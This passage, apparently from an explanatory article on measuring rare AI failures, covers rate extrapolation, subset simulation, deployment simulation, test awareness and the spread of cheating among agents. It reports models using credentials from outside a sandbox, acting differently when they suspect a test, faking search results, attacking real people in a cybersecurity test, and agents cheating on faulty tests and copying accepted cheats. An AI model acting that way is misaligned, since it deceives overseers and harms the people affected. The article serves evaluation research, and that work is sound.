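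For example, if a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, compliance falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. The line reaches 0.001% at α = 1, or one harmful response in about 100,000 direct samples on average. Extrapolating magnifies small measurement errors. If 100 responses at α = 0.7 happened to include two harmful ones instead of one, the line would reach 0.016% at α = 1, 16 times too high. The actual method reduces this problem by measuring compliance at steps of 0.05 and fitting the line to all the usable points.

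Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a small Alibaba model, with requests from a set of 200 in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. They took the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and divided them into those it granted at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never granted. They measured how often each method gave a higher probability estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. Their method matched direct sampling on this measure with up to 30 times fewer responses and beat importance sampling.

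The comparison with importance sampling is less favourable to the path method than it looks. Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used to control the importance weights. They also used a different model, benchmark and measure of success, so we can't tell which method is better from a saving of 30 times in one study and 10 to 20 times in the other.

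The score depends only on how the estimates rank the requests, so multiplying every estimate by ten would leave it unchanged. The division into two groups is also uncertain. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of success has a 37% chance of never succeeding in 100,000 attempts, and a single false alarm by the judge would put a safe request in the wrong group.

To rank two models, a tester needs estimates that are accurate, or wrong by about the same factor for both. Checking the estimate for one model can't show whether this is true. If the line bends downwards near α = 1 for one model and stays straight for another, a straight-line estimate will make the first look more dangerous than it is. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere.

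The method requires both models' logits at every step, but not the probability of a complete response. Pernice and Aranguri therefore suggest applying it to any test that a model can pass or fail, including a whole automated red-teaming process with many turns of conversation. They have not yet reported results for that.

### One small step at a time

Someone who can only send prompts and read the responses can't use any of the methods above. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026, presents RARETRAP, a method for this situation. It uses subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering.

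Subset simulation divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁ is a mild event, F₂ a more severe one that can happen only when F₁ does, and so on up to the target event F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂, given F₁) × … × P(F, given the event before it)

A probability of one in 10,000 could be the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which a tester can estimate from a modest sample.

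RARETRAP needs prompts that it can change gradually, so it starts with 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens. The conversion relies on another language model's numerical representation of each token. The results are odd strings rather than ordinary questions, but they come from an exactly specified distribution. The procedure is:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response.
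2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, and set a threshold at the lowest severity among them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to get 900 more. Reject any change that takes the response below the threshold, and apply a second rule that keeps the prompts in the proportions of the original distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000, until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.
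5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each threshold and the share of the final set that reaches the target.

The study measured overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not harmful in themselves. One target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. In the first 1,000 responses, the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

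0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response of that length, which is too few for a useful estimate. If all the responses in each set were independent, the relative error of the estimate would be about 17%. The real error is larger because each changed prompt resembles the one before it.

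### Twelve models and different prompts

The study compared ten models with publicly available weights, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On prompts from the same distribution, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts. In 16 of the 40 tests on the ten open models, the first 200 prompts produced enough severe responses to estimate their probability directly.

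GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, about 39 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. But even if all of Claude's overlong responses came from the 27% that passed the filter, its rate on those prompts would be about 0.12%, still less than a tenth of GPT-5.4's. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up all 20,000 tokens and the user would have received no text.

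These results can change greatly with the prompt distribution. The study tested two of the open models on prompts built with the token representations of Qwen3-0.6B, and again on prompts built with those of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Behaviour | Source of prompts | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% |
| Overlong answers | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% |
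| Repetitive answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Repetitive answers | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.09% |

Qwen3.8-27B gave overlong answers 55 times as often as Nemotron with the first kind of prompt and 13 times as often with the second. Nemotron was more repetitive with both, by a factor of 1.2 with the first and 7 with the second. Because the ratios depend on the kind of prompt, the study presents its probabilities as a controlled comparison between models, not as rates in real use.

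Two other models gave typical responses of similar length but differed in the tail. On the same distribution of prompts, the median response had 329 tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 386 for Nemotron Nano 9B, and their upper quartiles were even closer, at 527 and 510. But gpt-oss-20b gave overlong answers about twice as often (1.8% against 0.9%). Unlike the median, the average length would reveal this, because responses of 20,000 tokens alone add about 364 tokens to the average for gpt-oss-20b and 186 for Nemotron. If such responses were a thousand times rarer, they would add less than half a token to either average, and a tester would need a method like subset simulation to see the difference.

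RARETRAP is the only one of these methods that its researchers used to compare many models on the same inputs. They checked it against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs each, and the average estimate fell within direct sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four cases. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. They note that ties in severity scores, as when several responses have the same length, can bias the estimates.

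Length is easy to use as a severity score because a program can count tokens. Applying the method to harmful answers would require a judge that grades severity in fine steps. Each round keeps the responses with the highest grades, so the search would also collect answers that the judge wrongly graded as severe.

The severity score must also rise gradually as prompts get closer to causing a failure. If a model behaves normally on every prompt except those that contain one exact string, prompts that nearly match the string score no higher than any others. The thresholds would then steer the search towards anything else that makes responses slightly more severe, and it would probably never reach the trigger.

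## Do failure rates from tests hold in real use?

A failure rate that is accurate for a test can be wrong for real use. Users may send a different mix of queries, the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and one failure may lead to others. Any of these can also change which of two models is safer.

### When a rare kind of query becomes common

Suppose one query in a million asks a model to move money between bank accounts. Model L fails on one query in 100,000, whatever the subject. Model M fails on half of the banking queries but on only one in a million of the others. The developer then launches a banking tool, which raises the share of banking queries to one in a thousand.

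| Share of banking queries | Model L, failures per million queries | Model M, failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 | 1.5 |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 501 |

Before the launch, M fails about a seventh as often as L. Afterwards it fails 50 times as often, although neither model has changed. If a share ε of queries is of the rare kind, and a model fails at a rate of a on ordinary queries and b on the rare kind, its overall failure rate is

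(1 − ε) × a + ε × b

With these numbers, L becomes the safer model once banking queries make up more than about one in 56,000.

A tester who knew a and b for both models could work out the ranking for any mix of queries. But a test of a million random queries contains only one banking query on average, so the tester would learn almost nothing about b, just as forecasts from small tests miss rare kinds of input. Writing thousands of banking queries would solve this if someone thought of it before the launch. Less obvious changes can also affect failure rates. Rewording a request can make a harmful answer over a thousand times as likely, and the gaps between models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* changed with the source of the prompts.

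The Alignment Research Center warns that an estimate for one fixed input distribution may be a very poor guide to how often a catastrophe would happen in practice. It suggests testing on a wider distribution, for example by adding random noise to the training inputs or having another AI system modify them. The widest distribution, in which every possible input is equally likely, would include every dangerous input. But most of those might be inputs that no user would send, so a low failure rate there could offer little reassurance.

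### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test a new model on people's conversations with the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers drew random ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated judge then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate speech and inventing search results. After the new model's release, the same judge checked its responses in real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

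For three of these models, the team compared 60 predicted rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five, and the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well on average as the simulation. The simulation was more useful when rates changed, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9.

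The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But people used these models in similar ways, and the team cautions that old conversations may not reveal risks created by new abilities, as with the banking tool.

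OpenAI's older safety test consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly. The next table compares the test's results with those from real use for one kind of misbehaviour, helping with violent crime.

| Model | Unsafe responses in the older test | Unsafe responses in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

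The older test was wrong every time about whether the failure rate in real use would rise or fall. GPT-5 looked safest in the test but was the worst of the four in real use. The changes in real use were all less than twofold, and some may be due to chance. This is also the most extreme case. For hate speech, the older test was right about the direction all three times.

The older test also found no extremist content from any of the four models, but the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Across nine kinds of harmful content and three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the older test predicted 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism.

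Even an accurate rate for real use may not last. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts during those weeks may explain part of this. The study also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among other things, so its rates cover only some of ChatGPT's users.

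Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat results correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less.

### How rare a failure can a simulation find?

With about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least 0.003% of responses, or about one in 35,000. At that rate it would appear about 20 times, and almost certainly at least ten. They assume that their automated search finds anything that appears ten times or more. They could check this assumption against only one real example, the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1.

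At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below the 0.003% limit could occur about 70,000 times a day without the simulation revealing it. The limit is lower for known kinds of misbehaviour, because the judge checks for them and even one case counts. By the rule of three, finding none in 700,000 responses puts the rate below about one in 230,000.

For failures too rare to appear in the simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which would include more of the conversations likely to lead to failures and then correct for the resulting bias.

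### Does the model behave differently in a test?

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

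Reliably telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 125,000 scenarios per model, so these results give no reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5. The fall from 39% is far too large to be sampling error in any reasonably sized test. It could mean the newer models behave better, or that they are better at recognising a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

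If a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 3.1% of the sandbox scenarios. Suppose that it was suspicious in 96% of them, the rate found in a different test. Its misbehaviour rate when not suspicious would be zero if it misbehaved only when it thought that nothing was real, 3.1% if suspicion made no difference, and about 78% if it never misbehaved when suspicious, since all of its misbehaviour would then come from the other 4% of scenarios. These figures are only illustrative, because the 96% may not apply to the sandbox. They show that the sandbox rate alone can't establish how often the model misbehaves when it isn't suspicious.

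Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, assuming that suspicion had no effect on Mythos 5. AISI's figure makes that much suspicion plausible, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it.

A better measure would be how often suspicion affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes such a figure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Investigators reviewed test transcripts using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication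 of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

These percentages are high enough to change the order of the two models. If suspicion had prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of the sandbox scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, and had made no difference in the rest, their misbehaviour rates without suspicion would be about 5.4% and 5.2%. Opus 5.5 would then have a slightly lower rate than Mythos 5.2 instead of a slightly higher one.

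Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model that attacks because it thinks nobody is real might fail more often in tests than in real use. But Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

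Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models detecting that they were in a test.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning contained references to being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the simulated deployments, both measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

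A small difference between test results could be the only sign that a model is deliberately behaving well in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it believes it is in real use, and mistakes a test for real use once in 100,000 tries. Its failure rate in tests is five in a million, which hardly differs from that of a harmless model. In real use, it could be close to 50%. The Alignment Research Center argues that estimates of such tiny probabilities don't need to be precise, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe will do so far more often than a harmless model does by accident. The exception is a model that waits for something testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle.

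### When one failure leads to others

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent. This is reasonable when strangers each send a chatbot one question, but not when AI agents can see one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments to measure how cheating spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. In most experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

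When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of each member's code. The system automatically labelled code in this record as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

For a team of 16 such agents with p = 7%, the formula gives a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and the expected number of cheaters is 1.1. But if one cheats and the cheat is recorded as accepted, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round. Averaged over teams with and without a first cheat, about ten agents per team cheat in the second round, roughly nine times as many as the rate for a lone agent implies.

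The cheating rate for agents working alone was wrong even for the first round. In real teams, 33% of agents cheated before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

The same arithmetic applies to much rarer failures. Suppose an agent working alone fails once in a million tasks, and a developer gives one task each to a million agents in 1,000 separate teams of 1,000. If one agent fails, 94% of its teammates then fail too. The formula correctly gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, because the first failure in each team still happens independently. But the expected number of failures is about 940 instead of 1.

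When the rate is measured inside teams, the formula instead overestimates the chance of at least one failure among a million agents. The average rate there is 940 in a million, so the formula puts that chance at almost 100%. The actual chance is 63%, because the failures happen all at once or not at all.

A test with no failures is also less reassuring when one agent's failure can lead others to fail. If 3,000 agents working alone produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. But at a rate just under 0.1%, a team of 1,000 would still have about a 63% chance of at least one failure, which could then spread to nearly the whole team.

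### How far does cheating spread?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and the record did not show that the cheat had been accepted. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

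How often agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. With no accepted cheats in the record, 9% of agents running on GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 17% of those on GPT-5.6 Terra. After one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated more often, at 86% compared with 58%. With 78 agents per group, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is too large for that. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that a study by Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may change with the setting.

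The experiments give less evidence about how often such a chain starts, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test that honest work can't pass. Agents may be less likely to copy a failure that doesn't help them finish the task.

Failures can also depend on one another within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first problem also had an empty record, 32% cheated on the next. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the two rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. A test that starts a new conversation for every task would therefore miss most of this effect.

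Catching the first failure does not always prevent more. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests.
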